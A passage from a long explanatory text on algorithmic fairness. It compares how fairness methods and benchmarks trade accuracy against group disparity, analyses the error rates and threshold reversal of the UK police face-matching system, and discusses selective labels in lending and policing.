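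A method can reduce utility without reducing disparity. On data about crime rates in US communities, split into 16 groups, DRO had more than twice the squared error (0.99 against 0.41) and maximum disparity (2.49 against 1.07) of ordinary training.

### Why the gaps in accuracy hardly changed

VFair's advantage mostly disappears when utility is measured by accuracy. On Law School, the maximum gap in accuracy fell from 12.1 to 11.0 percentage points, but the gap varied by two or three points from run to run, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.32). The differences on Adult (p = 0.24) and COMPAS (p = 0.10) were not significant either. Yet VFair reduced the variance of individual losses by 76% to 88% on these three datasets.

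This is because accuracy changes only when a score crosses the decision threshold. Suppose two students would both pass the exam, and a model gives them scores of 0.9 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, it classifies the first correctly and the second incorrectly. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.64. If a method moves the scores to 0.7 and 0.4, the errors become 0.09 and 0.36, so the difference between them falls by more than half. But both classifications stay the same, so the accuracy of the students' groups does not change.

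A high p-value doesn't prove that VFair has no effect on accuracy gaps, since ten runs with this much variation could easily miss a one-point improvement. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the maximum gap fell from 3.6 to 2.7 points and the worst group's accuracy rose from 89.8% to 91.1%, though the paper gives no p-values for this dataset.

Wang and colleagues also divided three test sets at random into 4, 10 or 20 groups and compared prediction errors. VFair had the lowest maximum and total disparity in almost every case. Random groups have no systematic differences, so the measured gaps come from chance, and any method that makes individual losses more alike will shrink them. The test therefore doesn't show whether VFair would help a group for which the model makes systematically larger errors.

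### Levelling down

DRO's result on Law School is an extreme case of levelling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, also apply the term to cases like this one, in which every group ends up worse off. They blame the way researchers measure fairness. A gap shrinks by the same amount whether a developer raises the lower value or lowers the higher one, so minimizing the gap does not favor raising the lower value.

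Suppose a screening system finds 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another, and each group has 1,000 people with cancer. If a developer equalized the rates at 70%, the system would miss 200 more cancers in the first group and find no more in the second.

Mittelstadt and colleagues object to losses of this kind, which do nothing for the worse-off group. They argue that in medicine such losses harm people for no reason. They also think levelling down shows a lack of equal concern for the people affected and can stigmatize the group it is meant to help. In their view, it fails equality law's aim of improving the position of disadvantaged people and conflicts with most theories of distributive justice, including prioritarianism and sufficientarianism, the view that what matters is whether everyone has enough.

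One reply is that equality has value in itself, so an outcome can be better in one respect even if it is better for nobody. But most people who hold this view also care about welfare, and few would accept 200 missed cancers for the sake of equal rates. Mittelstadt and colleagues count such pluralist forms of egalitarianism among the theories that levelling down fails to satisfy.

A more practical reply is that equal performance creates pressure for change. If a hospital's system works equally badly for everyone, its more influential patients also have a reason to demand a better one. Hardt and colleagues make a similar point about a lender's incentives under equalized odds. A developer who relied on this reply would need evidence that the loss leads to improvement. Mittelstadt and colleagues examine possible justifications for levelling down and find that the field doesn't currently do the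 measurement, reporting or analysis needed to support any of them. They conclude that levelling down can rarely be justified in practice.

The objection is also weaker where groups compete for a fixed number of places. If a university admits fewer men so that it can admit more women, the men's lower selection rate directly benefits the women. This isn't levelling down in the sense that Mittelstadt and colleagues criticize, although the two can't be told apart from men's selection rates alone.

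Their alternative is *levelling up* through minimum rate constraints. A developer sets a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. For example, the system might have to find at least 85% of cancers in each group. The second group's rate would then have to rise from 70% to 85%, while the first group's could stay at 90%. This would leave a gap of 5 points without lowering either group's rate. The approach resembles the bounded group loss of Agarwal and colleagues.

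A floor also has drawbacks. Finding more cancers with the same model means lowering the threshold, which sends more healthy people for further tests. Mittelstadt and colleagues mention health authorities that can screen only a fixed share of the population. Such an authority could give the second group extra tests only by giving the first group fewer, so it would again have to choose between the groups.

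A method can lower overall utility substantially and still raise the worst group's utility, so a large overall loss is not always pure levelling down. When Wang and colleagues measured utility on CelebA by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, DRO lowered the overall score from 91.4 to 77.5 but raised the worst group's score from 70.2 to 74.3. VFair did better on both scores, with 91.9 overall and 75.7 for the worst group, but its maximum disparity was 14.4 points, against 3.9 for DRO. DRO's loss of overall utility could be defensible if no such alternative were available.

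### How low should the bar be?

Before these experiments, software researchers had looked for a standard way to decide whether a reduction in disparity was worth the loss of accuracy. Fairea, a benchmarking tool from 2021, compares each method for reducing disparity with a deliberately crude one. It replaces a random 10% of the original model's predictions with a single constant answer, then 20%, and so on up to 100%. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) explains that any reasonable method should do better than this.

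If Fairea replaces a share m of the predictions, the expected results are

gap in selection rates = (1 − m) × original gap

accuracy = (1 − m) × original accuracy + m × accuracy of the constant answer

At m = 1, everyone gets the same decision and the gap is zero. The points in between form a line, and Fairea assigns a method to one of five regions by its position relative to that line and the original model.

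| Region | Utility | Disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Higher | Lower |
| Good | Lower, but above the line | Lower |
| Bad | Lower, and below the line | Lower |
| Inverted | Higher | Higher |
| Lose-lose | Lower | Higher |

*Fix Fairness, Don't Ruin Accuracy* (2023) found that most existing techniques had a poor trade-off even by Fairea's standard. *Diversity Drives Fairness* (2024) applied Fairea to intersectional groups and found that existing methods fell in the lose-lose region in 6.4% to 29.2% of cases. The paper's own method, FairHOME, did so in 3.8% of cases and reached the win-win or good region in 87.7%.

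A "good" result can still be far from the best available. In the earlier example with two equally large groups and evenly spread chances of repaying, the most accurate classifier is right 71.25% of the time and has a gap of 0.25, while approving everyone would be right 50% of the time. Fairea's line therefore passes through an accuracy of 60.6% at a gap of 0.125, but the best classifier with that gap has an accuracy of 70.9%. A method that halves the gap could lose 10 points of accuracy and still count as good, although a loss of 0.3 points would have been enough. *ABCFair* (2024) describes Fairea's baseline as the "worst possible" trade-off.

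*ABCFair* also questions the idea of a single ranking of methods. It compares 10 methods under 7 definitions of fairness, 3 ways of representing the protected attributes and 2 kinds of output, which makes 42 possible settings. It argues that a benchmark has limited practical value unless its setting matches the intended use.

### Post-processing the most accurate model

A stricter baseline is the best result achievable by adjusting an accurate model's thresholds. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, used this baseline on five US census tasks and a medical survey, training 11,000 models. For each dataset, they combined standard models and five fairness methods into 20 algorithms and tried each with 50 random settings. They measured disparity as the larger of the gaps between groups in true positive rate and false positive rate.

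Hundreds of papers have reported improvements over post-processing, which sets a separate threshold for each group after training. Cruz and Hardt identify two errors in these comparisons. First, many papers required exactly equal error rates from post-processing but allowed some disparity from the new method, which made the new method's task easier. Second, the new method often started from a better model. For example, a method that uses boosted decision trees might beat a post-processed logistic regression simply because the trees predict better.

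Their solution to the second problem is *unprocessing*, which recovers the unconstrained accuracy hidden in a fair model. The comparison has three steps:

1. Take each model's scores and choose the group thresholds that give the highest accuracy, with no limit on disparity.
2. Select the single model with the highest accuracy after this step.
3. Choose its thresholds again under a limit on disparity, and repeat for limits in steps of 0.01.

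Suppose a new method has an accuracy of 0.80 at a gap of 0.05, and a post-processed logistic regression has 0.78 at the same gap. If unprocessing raises these accuracies to 0.84 and 0.80, the new method started with much better scores. Post-processing those scores might give an accuracy of 0.81 at a gap of 0.05, in which case the special training did not improve accuracy at that gap.

Cruz and Hardt found that post-processing the most accurate model matched or beat all the other models at every level of disparity. When a fairness method had produced that model, its advantage came from more accurate scores. Exponentiated gradient, one of the better alternatives, took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model.

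This agrees with the theory that group-specific thresholds minimize error under a disparity limit if the scores are close to the true probabilities. Cruz and Hardt acknowledge that counterexamples exist for other models, but found none in their data. They tested only tabular data, so the result may not hold for images or text. Where the law forbids using a person's group in the decision, the relevant comparison is among methods that don't need it. Cruz and Hardt take no position on whether anyone should equalize error rates.

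### What would a rerun have shown?

The method that did best in Cruz and Hardt's comparison looks much worse in a recent one. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025; current version July 2026) compares ordinary training with four alternatives on four of the same census tasks. One alternative sets group thresholds to satisfy equalized odds. The study uses 28 splits of the data by year or state and five random seeds, for a total of 560 combinations of task, split and seed, and repeats each with different shares of the race and sex labels hidden from the methods.

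| Average change from ordinary training | Everyone | Worst race-by-sex group |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −13.3 points | −13.3 points |
| Balanced accuracy | −5.7 points | −3.2 points |

In return, the largest gap in error rates between race-by-sex groups fell by 8.7 points. The trade-off varied widely by task. For predicting whether people had moved house, accuracy fell by 22.8 points and the gap by only 4.6. For predicting income, accuracy fell by 9.5 points and the gap by 13.6.

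Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate (the share of negative outcomes that a classifier predicts correctly). It can rise when accuracy falls. If 80 of 100 people have a positive outcome, a classifier that predicts a positive outcome for everyone has an accuracy of 80% but a balanced accuracy of 50%. A second classifier that correctly predicts 65% of the positive outcomes and 65% of the negative ones scores 65% on both measures. Switching to the second classifier lowers accuracy by 15 points and raises balanced accuracy by 15 points.

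Tomar fitted the threshold method for balanced accuracy and the other models for ordinary accuracy, so part of the 13.3-point loss comes from the change of objective rather than from the fairness constraint. The 5.7-point loss is probably too low, because an unconstrained model fitted for balanced accuracy would probably have scored higher than the ordinary one. Neither figure isolates the loss caused by equalized odds. Unprocessing removes this kind of mismatch in objectives.

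The different objectives probably also explain much of the disagreement with Cruz and Hardt, who chose thresholds for ordinary accuracy. They also allowed limited disparity instead of requiring equal error rates, and gave the method complete group labels. So Tomar's figures are evidence about one common way of using group thresholds and don't overturn the earlier result.

Tomar then tests whether improvements for race or sex separately harm smaller groups. An improvement is a case in which a method narrows a race or sex gap by at least one point compared with ordinary training. The test flags an improvement if the same gap widens by at least one point between race-by-sex groups, or if the accuracy of the worst such group falls by at least half a point. It flagged 94.2% of the threshold method's 15,147 improvements.

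However, the test also flags a lot of noise. Tomar applied it to pairs of ordinarily trained models that differed only in their random seed. When the second model happened to have a smaller race or sex gap than the first, the test flagged the improvement 55.0% of the time. A typical test set has about 12 race-by-sex groups, some of them small, so the worst group's accuracy often drops by half a point by chance. The test flagged reweighing, which adjusts how much each person counts in training, only 29.6% of the time.

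The 94.2% figure is still well above the rate for reruns, and so is the figure for balanced accuracy (74.6% against 50.2%). However, most of these models lost so much accuracy that few organisations would choose them. Only 1.7% of the threshold method's improvements (256 cases) came from models within one point of ordinary accuracy. The test flagged 61.7% of those (95% confidence interval 53.5% to 70.1%). This interval includes the 55.0% for reruns, so the study doesn't show that the threshold method hides more regressions than chance would among models that someone might realistically use.

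Tomar interprets the pattern as levelling down, since the worst group and the population lose the same amount of accuracy. But the worst group after the change is often not the same group as before. Tomar therefore followed each group separately and measured how much more accuracy the hardest-hit group lost than the population. The median difference was 7.6 points, compared with 5.6 for reruns. With balanced accuracy, it was 5.6 points, compared with 6.2 for reruns. Chance alone would therefore produce most of the apparent concentration of harm in one group. However, a different group became the worst in 73.4% of flagged cases, compared with 58.4% for reruns.

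The choice of best method can also change with the random seed. Tomar used several rules to pick a method, such as the smallest gap in error rates among models within one point of ordinary accuracy. Two runs with complete labels and different seeds led to different choices in 53.8% of cases, while hiding group labels changed the choice in only 37.3%. A new seed also changed which records were used for training, so the differences between runs don't come only from randomness inside the algorithms. Still, a different seed could often have changed the best method reported from a single run. Some changes are also meaningless, because with no group labels at all, two of the four alternatives become ordinary training, and the study's rule broke the resulting ties alphabetically. Counting the identical models as one reduced the rate of changed choices in that setting from 60.2% to 43.7%.

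### Choices that change the result

A published result depends on many choices besides the random seed, including how to treat missing values, which inputs to use, where to set the threshold and which people to include in the test. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) proposes a *multiverse analysis*, a method from psychology in which the researcher tries every combination of the plausible options. Six decisions with three options each would produce 729 "universes", each with its own fairness score. The paper demonstrates the method on a model that predicts public health insurance coverage.

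The spread of scores shows how much a result depends on choices that papers often leave unexplained. Reporting the spread also guards against "fairness hacking", in which a developer tries many versions and reports only the most favourable. The analysis should include evaluation choices as well as training choices, because a developer can improve the reported figure by changing only the test.

*Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) shows how the choice of utility measure and training settings can affect a study's conclusion. It examines a training method that protects privacy by limiting each person's influence on the model and adding random noise. Earlier research had found that this method reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others. A 2023 study suggested that the problem largely disappears if developers choose the training settings specifically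 for the private model, but it measured performance by the area under the ROC curve instead of accuracy.

Demelius and colleagues used six datasets and tried up to 384 combinations of settings. On Adult, private training worsened the gap in accuracy between men and women but not the gap in the area under the curve. Choosing settings for the private model often gave a better combination of utility and disparity, but it didn't reliably remove the disparity added by private training. The paper also describes earlier findings that very strong privacy protection can reduce disparity because the model becomes more random, which is another way of approaching the uniform predictor.

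Recent papers that introduce new methods usually report accuracy with one or two gaps between groups. In *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) add a penalty for differences between two groups' distributions of predictions. They report smaller gaps in selection rates and true positive rates on five datasets, with competitive accuracy. They also find that their results are more stable than those of earlier penalties when the penalty's weight varies. This stability matters because a method that works only at one carefully chosen weight may fail on new data.

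The 2026 experiments in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* compare methods at a similar level of disparity, as Cruz and Hardt recommend. For each method, the paper reports the lowest log loss among versions that at least halve the average significant excess of ordinary training. Its own method, SAFER, had the lowest log loss on all five datasets. On Adult, SAFER's log loss was 0.383, against 0.411 for the closest competitor, but on German Credit the gap was only 0.001, within the margin of error. Adversarial debiasing, an older method, never reached the required reduction. The comparison favours SAFER to some extent, because SAFER was designed to reduce this disparity measure and some of the older methods used different underlying models.

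### Retraining at nine thresholds

The same paper shows how a benchmark can go wrong when the utility measure ignores the threshold. It retrained SAFER for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and compared each version with ordinary training at the same threshold, using five seeds. Half the people in its COMPAS data reoffended, so a classifier that gives everyone the same label has an accuracy of 0.500.

| Threshold (COMPAS) | Change in significant excess | Accuracy | Log loss |
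|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.615 |
| 0.3 | −0.089 | 0.500 | 0.623 |
| 0.4 | −0.131 | 0.535 | 0.633 |
| 0.5 | −0.084 | 0.631 | 0.640 |
| 0.6 | −0.069 | 0.531 | 0.643 |
| 0.9 | −0.011 | 0.502 | 0.615 |

SAFER reduced disparity most at a threshold of 0.4, where the classifier's accuracy was only 53.5%. At 0.3, it also reduced disparity substantially, but only by giving nearly everyone the same label. Of the nine thresholds, 0.5 was the only one where SAFER clearly reduced disparity and accuracy was well above what giving everyone the same label would achieve.

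None of this is visible in the log loss, which stayed between 0.615 and 0.643 at all nine thresholds. A uniform predictor has a higher log loss, 0.69, so the scores remained informative even when the decisions based on them were almost useless. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* warns that extreme thresholds produce nearly constant classifiers with trivially low disparity. On COMPAS, the warning also seems to apply to moderate thresholds such as 0.4 and 0.6. For a system that makes yes-or-no decisions, utility should be measured at the same threshold as disparity.

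The effects were smaller on the other two datasets. On Adult, accuracy ranged from 0.696 to 0.843, and disparity fell slightly at every threshold, though some of the changes were smaller than the variation between seeds. German Credit again had almost no significant gaps to remove.

### What the datasets leave out

Many of these experiments share the same few datasets. VFair, SAFER and the privacy study all use both Adult and COMPAS. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Lin and Booth, 2026), whose method reduces disparity without recorded group membership, also uses both. Success on Adult in ten papers is much weaker evidence than success on ten different populations, especially if researchers keep adjusting their methods until they work on Adult. The newer census tasks in Cruz and Hardt and in Tomar have far more records, but they still come from a single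 national survey.

The tasks can also be remote from real decisions. The task in Adult is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, which lenders and employers can usually find out by asking. In one of the privacy study's tests, the two "groups" are handwritten twos and eights, with most of the eights removed from the data. Such a test can show how an algorithm treats a rare category, but it provides little evidence about discrimination.

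Benchmarks also treat the recorded outcomes as the truth. *How to be fair?* (2024) points out that if researchers suspect a dataset of bias, the accuracy and fairness they measure on it will be biased too. It therefore calls the usual trade-off between accuracy and fairness false, and cites controlled experiments in which researchers had both biased and unbiased labels. In Rychener and colleagues' example of biased records, an ordinary benchmark would have counted the improvement as a loss. Without better labels for at least some people, a benchmark can't distinguish this case from one where the records are correct.

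Finally, nobody in these datasets receives a decision from the tested models, so the experiments don't measure the consequences of errors. Depending on the application, a 5-point loss of accuracy could mean unnecessary medical tests, refused loans or a few badly chosen advertisements. The datasets of past outcomes also don't show how people respond to the models' decisions, which would require following them afterwards. Applicants who expect a refusal may stop applying, and a borrower who gets a loan may build a credit history that changes their later scores.

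## Disparity and thresholds in systems in use

In 2024, UK police raised the threshold of a national face-matching system to reduce disparities between groups. They lowered it again a month later because the system was producing fewer leads.

Police use this system when they have a picture of an unknown person, for example from a security camera or a phone. Software compares the picture with photographs of people taken in custody and gives each photograph a similarity score. Photographs that score above a threshold become candidates, which a trained operator and then an investigating officer examine. A positive decision by the software therefore puts someone on a list of possible suspects. The *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, describes a database of about 19 million custody photographs and around 25,000 searches a month.

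The system makes an error if it fails to return the photograph of an unknown person who is in the database, or if it returns any candidate for one who isn't. The *true positive rate* here is the share of searches for people in the database that return the right photograph, and the *false positive rate* is the share of searches for people outside it that return at least one candidate.

### Error rates at five thresholds

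The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports both rates for the software the police use. The laboratory, which the Home Office commissioned, photographed 401 volunteers, mostly actors, extras and police cadets. It searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, split equally by sex and among Asian, black and white people. It ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's photograph in the database and 3,914 without it. The rates below are percentages, and each gap is the maximum disparity among the three ethnic groups.

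| Threshold | False positives: Asian | Black | White | Gap | True positives: Asian | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 43.7 | 51.0 | 11.6 | 39.4 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 18.6 | 23.7 | 2.4 | 21.3 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 0.04 | 5.5 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 98.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 99.2 | 96.8 | 96.9 | 2.4 |
| 0.90 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.9 | 86.9 | 91.3 | 11.0 |

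Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 eliminates the gap in false positives but opens a gap of 11 points in true positives. An analyst who measured only false positives would choose 0.90, and one who measured only true positives would choose 0.70. Equalized odds covers both gaps, and if it is measured by the larger one, the best of the five thresholds is 0.85, where that gap is 2.4 points. At that threshold, the software still found 97.4% of the people in the database overall, compared with 99.0% at 0.80.

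Without a threshold, both gaps would almost disappear, as they do when a lender approves everybody. But officers would then have to reject a list of wrong faces whenever the person they were looking for wasn't in the database.

The figures for ethnic groups also hide differences between men and women. At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 9.9% for black women and 0.4% for black men. At 0.90, black men had the lowest true positive rate of any combination of ethnicity and sex (83.0%). The group with the worst results therefore depends on the threshold and the type of error.

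It is also unclear whom a low true positive rate disadvantages. A guilty person benefits when a search fails to find them, but the victim of the crime may be harmed. Police also use the system to identify missing or dead people, and in those cases no guilty person benefits from a failed search.

### How firm are the test results?

The most widely quoted comparison is between black and white women. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for black women at certain settings. This matches the rates of 9.9% for black women and 0.1% for white women at a threshold of 0.80. But the rate for white women has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, as large as the rate itself. This suggests that the rate comes from a single false positive in roughly 800 searches, in which case a second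 would have halved the ratio.

The ratio also falls quickly at lower thresholds, although the difference grows:

| Threshold | Black women | White women | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 71.6% | 14.9% | 56.7 points | 4.8 |
| 0.75 | 38.5% | 3.2% | 35.3 points | 12 |
| 0.80 | 9.9% | 0.1% | 9.8 points | 99 |

The existence of a disparity at 0.80 is much more certain than the exact ratio. The rate for black women has a 95% interval of about 5% to 15%, so it is clearly higher than the rates for white women and black men. The laboratory didn't adjust its tests for the number of comparisons. If it had adjusted for the six comparisons of false positive rates, the differences by ethnicity and between black men and black women would have remained significant (p < 0.001 for both), but the overall difference between men and women (p = 0.025) would not.

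At a threshold of 0.85, the false positive rate was 1.2% for black women and zero for white women. The laboratory considered the variation in false positives too small to be statistically significant, but only 60 of the volunteers were black women, and a larger test might have found the same difference to be significant. The laboratory counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups aren't significant, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who suspects a disparity.

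Actual searches are also harder than those in the test. The test pictures were generally sharp and well posed, while a picture from a security camera may be blurred or taken from a bad angle. True matches then tend to get lower scores, so a high threshold excludes more of them.

The police database is also about 100 times as large, and each additional photograph could produce a false match. If every photograph added the same independent chance, a false positive rate of 0.2% with 180,000 photographs would become about 19% with 19 million. This is a rough upper estimate, because some faces produce many more false matches than others. Still, the false positive rates and the gaps between groups may not apply to the full database.

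### The threshold that lasted a month

According to Wilding and Boffey, who saw internal police documents, police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the UK's police forces, then ordered forces to raise the threshold. It reversed the order the following month after forces complained that they were losing investigative leads. According to the documents, the higher threshold greatly reduced the impact of bias by race, age and gender. But with the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%.

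The council and the Home Office refused to tell the journalists what threshold was in use, but the Home Office says the operational setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's test, the rate was over 99% at thresholds of 0.75 and below, and 99.0% at 0.80. The police were therefore probably using a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the test found substantial gaps in false positives.

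The fall from 56% to 14% is a fall in the selection rate, which counts wrong candidates as well as right ones. It doesn't show how much utility the police lost. Two extreme cases, both consistent with the published figures, lead to opposite conclusions:

| Per 100 searches | Most old leads were wrong | All old leads were right |
|---|---|---|
| Right leads at the old threshold | 15 | 56 |
| Wrong leads at the old threshold | 41 | 0 |
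| Right leads at the higher threshold | 14 | 14 |
| Wrong leads at the higher threshold | 0 | 0 |

The middle column assumes that police searches have the same true positive rates as the test, 99% at the old threshold and 92% at the higher one. If all 14 remaining leads were right, about 15 of every 100 searches were for someone in the database, and the higher threshold removed 41 wrong leads and only one right one. Keeping the old threshold would make sense only if missing the right person were nearly 40 times as bad as pursuing a wrong lead.

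In the last column, the higher threshold removed three quarters of the correct identifications and no wrong ones. This could happen if real pictures were so poor that most true matches had low scores. The true figures are probably somewhere in between. To find them, the police would need to know how many of the lost leads were correct.

The police lead for the database defended the reversal in comments published by the news site DESIblitz, saying it was meant to protect the public from people who could cause harm. This is an argument about decision utility, and it could justify accepting some disparity. But the benefit depends on the number of correct leads, which the published figures don't include. The burden falls mainly on people in the custody database, who had no part in choosing the threshold.

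### Who ends up on the list?

The false positive rates above are broken down by the ethnicity of the unknown person in each search. But a false match harms a different person, whose custody photograph appears in the results and who may become a suspect. The National Physical Laboratory therefore also counted the wrong candidates by ethnicity. The table gives the percentage of top-ranked wrong candidates from each group, for searches where the unknown person wasn't in the database.

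| | No threshold, balanced searches | Threshold 0.70, balanced searches | Threshold 0.70, searches matching arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 17 | 20 | 4 |
| Asian men | 19 | 19 | 27 |
| Black women | 20 | 37 | 9 |
| Black men | 15 | 12 | 16 |
| White women | 17 | 8 | 14 |
| White men | 13 | 4 | 29 |
| Searches with any candidate | 100 | 34 | 13 |

With equal numbers of searches for each group, adding a threshold makes both groups better off but increases the disparity between them. Per 1,000 searches, the top candidate is a black woman about 200 times without a threshold and 126 times with a threshold of 0.70. For white men, the count falls from 130 to 14. The ratio between the groups therefore rises from 1.5 to 9, and the difference from 70 to 112. Someone who judged the two settings by disparity alone would prefer no threshold, even though black women would then be wrongly listed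 more often.

The last column of the table shows the results when the mix of searches matches the people whom police arrest. White men are now the largest group among the wrong candidates, at 29%, because they make up 69% of the arrests used in the calculation. Black women make up 9% of the wrong candidates but only 1% of those arrested. The group that stands out therefore depends on whether one counts the wrong candidates or compares each group's share of them with its share of arrests. This calculation still uses the test's balanced database, so the shares in actual police searches would differ.

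The laboratory concludes that the mix of people the police search for can affect these outcomes more than bias in the algorithm does. That mix depends on earlier human decisions. In a related use of face matching, South Wales Police officers choose people to scan during encounters. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) cites figures from a freedom of information request showing that ethnic minority people made up 24% of those selected in 2025 but about 7% of the population. Officers therefore scanned them about four times as often per head as other people. At that rate, even an algorithm with identical error rates for every group would produce more false matches per head for ethnic minorities.

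This comparison with the population is a selection-rate measure, so it ignores outcomes, a weakness discussed earlier. It can't distinguish officers who single out minorities from officers who scan everyone they have a good reason to identify, if those reasons arise more often for some groups.

### What happened after the reversal

The findings took a long time to become public. *Police*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026), dates the laboratory's first draft findings to March 2024. Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, and the Home Office published the report in December 2025. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, had heard about the problem only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

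The Home Office responded by buying a new algorithm, and planned to begin operational tests in early 2026. The Home Office says police can use the algorithm at settings where its performance doesn't vary significantly between demographic groups. As with the old algorithm, finding no significant difference is weaker evidence of equal performance than a narrow confidence interval around zero. Whether those settings produce enough leads for police to keep using them also matters, since the old algorithm had a setting with little bias too.

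In the meantime, the Home Office relied on human checks. It argued that training and guidance protect people from the bias because two people review every potential match and must look for other evidence. The laboratory tested only the algorithm, so its results can't show whether these checks work. Reviewers could remove most of the disparity by rejecting wrong candidates from every group, or preserve it if the wrong candidates look convincing.

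The government asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the system and whether the bias had affected anyone. The inspectors reported in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's account, they found that some investigators didn't know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence. Some acted on matches without making enough further enquiries, which led to inappropriate action in a small number of cases. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. These findings weaken the Home Office's argument, but they don't show how often the checks fail or whether they fail more often for some groups.

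The system was also returning more possible matches than before. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-matching software, cites inspection figures of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% (about 216,000) returned at least one possible match. Like the earlier 56%, this figure includes an unknown number of wrong matches.

Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database as of November 2025, according to Wilding and Boffey. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because officers don't always record their searches. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* describes how police arrested a man named Choudhury for a crime 100 miles away, although he offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton that day. His photograph was on the police system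 only because of an earlier wrongful arrest in 2021. The second arrest added another photograph, which he fears could cause more false matches.

One case can't establish a disparity, but this one illustrates how a group's past treatment can affect its later risk. If police wrongly arrest people from one group more often, more of that group's innocent members will be in the database. The group will then face more false matches per person, even if the algorithm is equally accurate for everyone.

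The government now plans new legislation. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published a week before the inspection findings, proposes specific powers and duties for police use of face matching and an independent body to monitor compliance and enforce standards.

### Outcomes nobody observes

When a police search returns nobody, officers usually don't know whether the right person was in the database, so they can't calculate the true positive rate from their own records. This is why the laboratory needed volunteers whose identity it knew. Lenders have the same problem with the applicants they refuse. Researchers call outcomes that only some decisions reveal *selective labels*.

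Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that when outcomes are known only for accepted people, a gap of zero among them in base rates, accuracy or true positive rates doesn't guarantee a gap of zero in the population. The gap in true positive rates among accepted people is always zero, because everyone in the calculation has a positive decision by definition.

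The earlier lending example shows the size of the errors. In group A, 16 of the 30 applicants the lender refuses would have repaid, and in group B, 15 of the 50 would have. The lender doesn't know these figures, so it might estimate them with a model. Suppose the model gives every refused applicant a 0.30 chance of repaying.

| Gap (A − B) | Everyone, true outcomes | Approved people only | Refused people filled in |
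|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Accuracy | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| True positive rate | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

The model is right on average for group B but underestimates group A, where 53% of the refused applicants would have repaid. This one mistake makes the gap in base rates look too small and the other two gaps look too large. Valdrighi and colleagues give a formula for the distortion. For base rates, it is

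measured gap = true gap + r_A × ε_A − r_B × ε_B

where r is the share of a group that the lender refuses and ε is the model's average error for those people. In the example, r_A × ε_A is 0.30 × (0.30 − 0.53) = −0.07 and the term for group B is zero, so the measured gap is 0.30 − 0.07 = 0.23. For accuracy, the distortion has the opposite sign. A model that is equally wrong about both groups still distorts the gap if the lender refuses more people in one of them.

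A lender that wants to keep the true gap in base rates or accuracy below 0.10 could therefore require a measured gap of at most 0.05 and a distortion of at most 0.05. But it can't check the distortion directly, because ε depends on the missing outcomes. Valdrighi and colleagues estimate it from people whom the lender accepted under its current or earlier policies, giving more weight to those who resemble the people it now refuses. If 10% of refused applicants but only 2% of accepted ones have a certain credit history, each accepted applicant with that history gets a weight of five.

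This works only if the lender has accepted at least some people of every kind. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore make their algorithm try some decisions it would otherwise avoid. In partly simulated environments, it was about as fair and performed about as well as an algorithm with access to all outcomes. An actual lender would have to make some loans it expects to lose money on, which could also harm the borrowers. The equivalent for the police would be to investigate people with low similarity scores, most of them innocent. Tests with volunteers avoid that harm, but their usefulness depends on how closely they resemble real searches.

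Sometimes outcomes are missing for people with high scores. If a judge detains a defendant because of a high COMPAS score, nobody learns whether that defendant would have reoffended if released. The false positive rates in the COMPAS dispute can therefore describe only defendants who had an opportunity to reoffend.

Past decisions also provide more information about stricter thresholds than about more lenient ones. A lender that approves everyone with a score of at least 620 can use its repayment records to calculate how many good and bad loans it would have made at 650. It can't do the same for 600, because it has no repayment records for people who scored between 600 and 619. Even the calculation for 650 assumes that applicants would behave the same way, although some might stop applying or go to another lender.

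The police could resolve the uncertainty about the higher threshold in the same way. They would need to store the score of each candidate returned at the lower threshold and record whether the investigation confirmed the match. They could then count the right and wrong leads that a higher threshold would have removed in each group. The result would still depend on whether investigators had checked each candidate properly. But according to CaraComp, the inspectors found that police didn't always log their use of the system.

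## What papers, software and practitioners report

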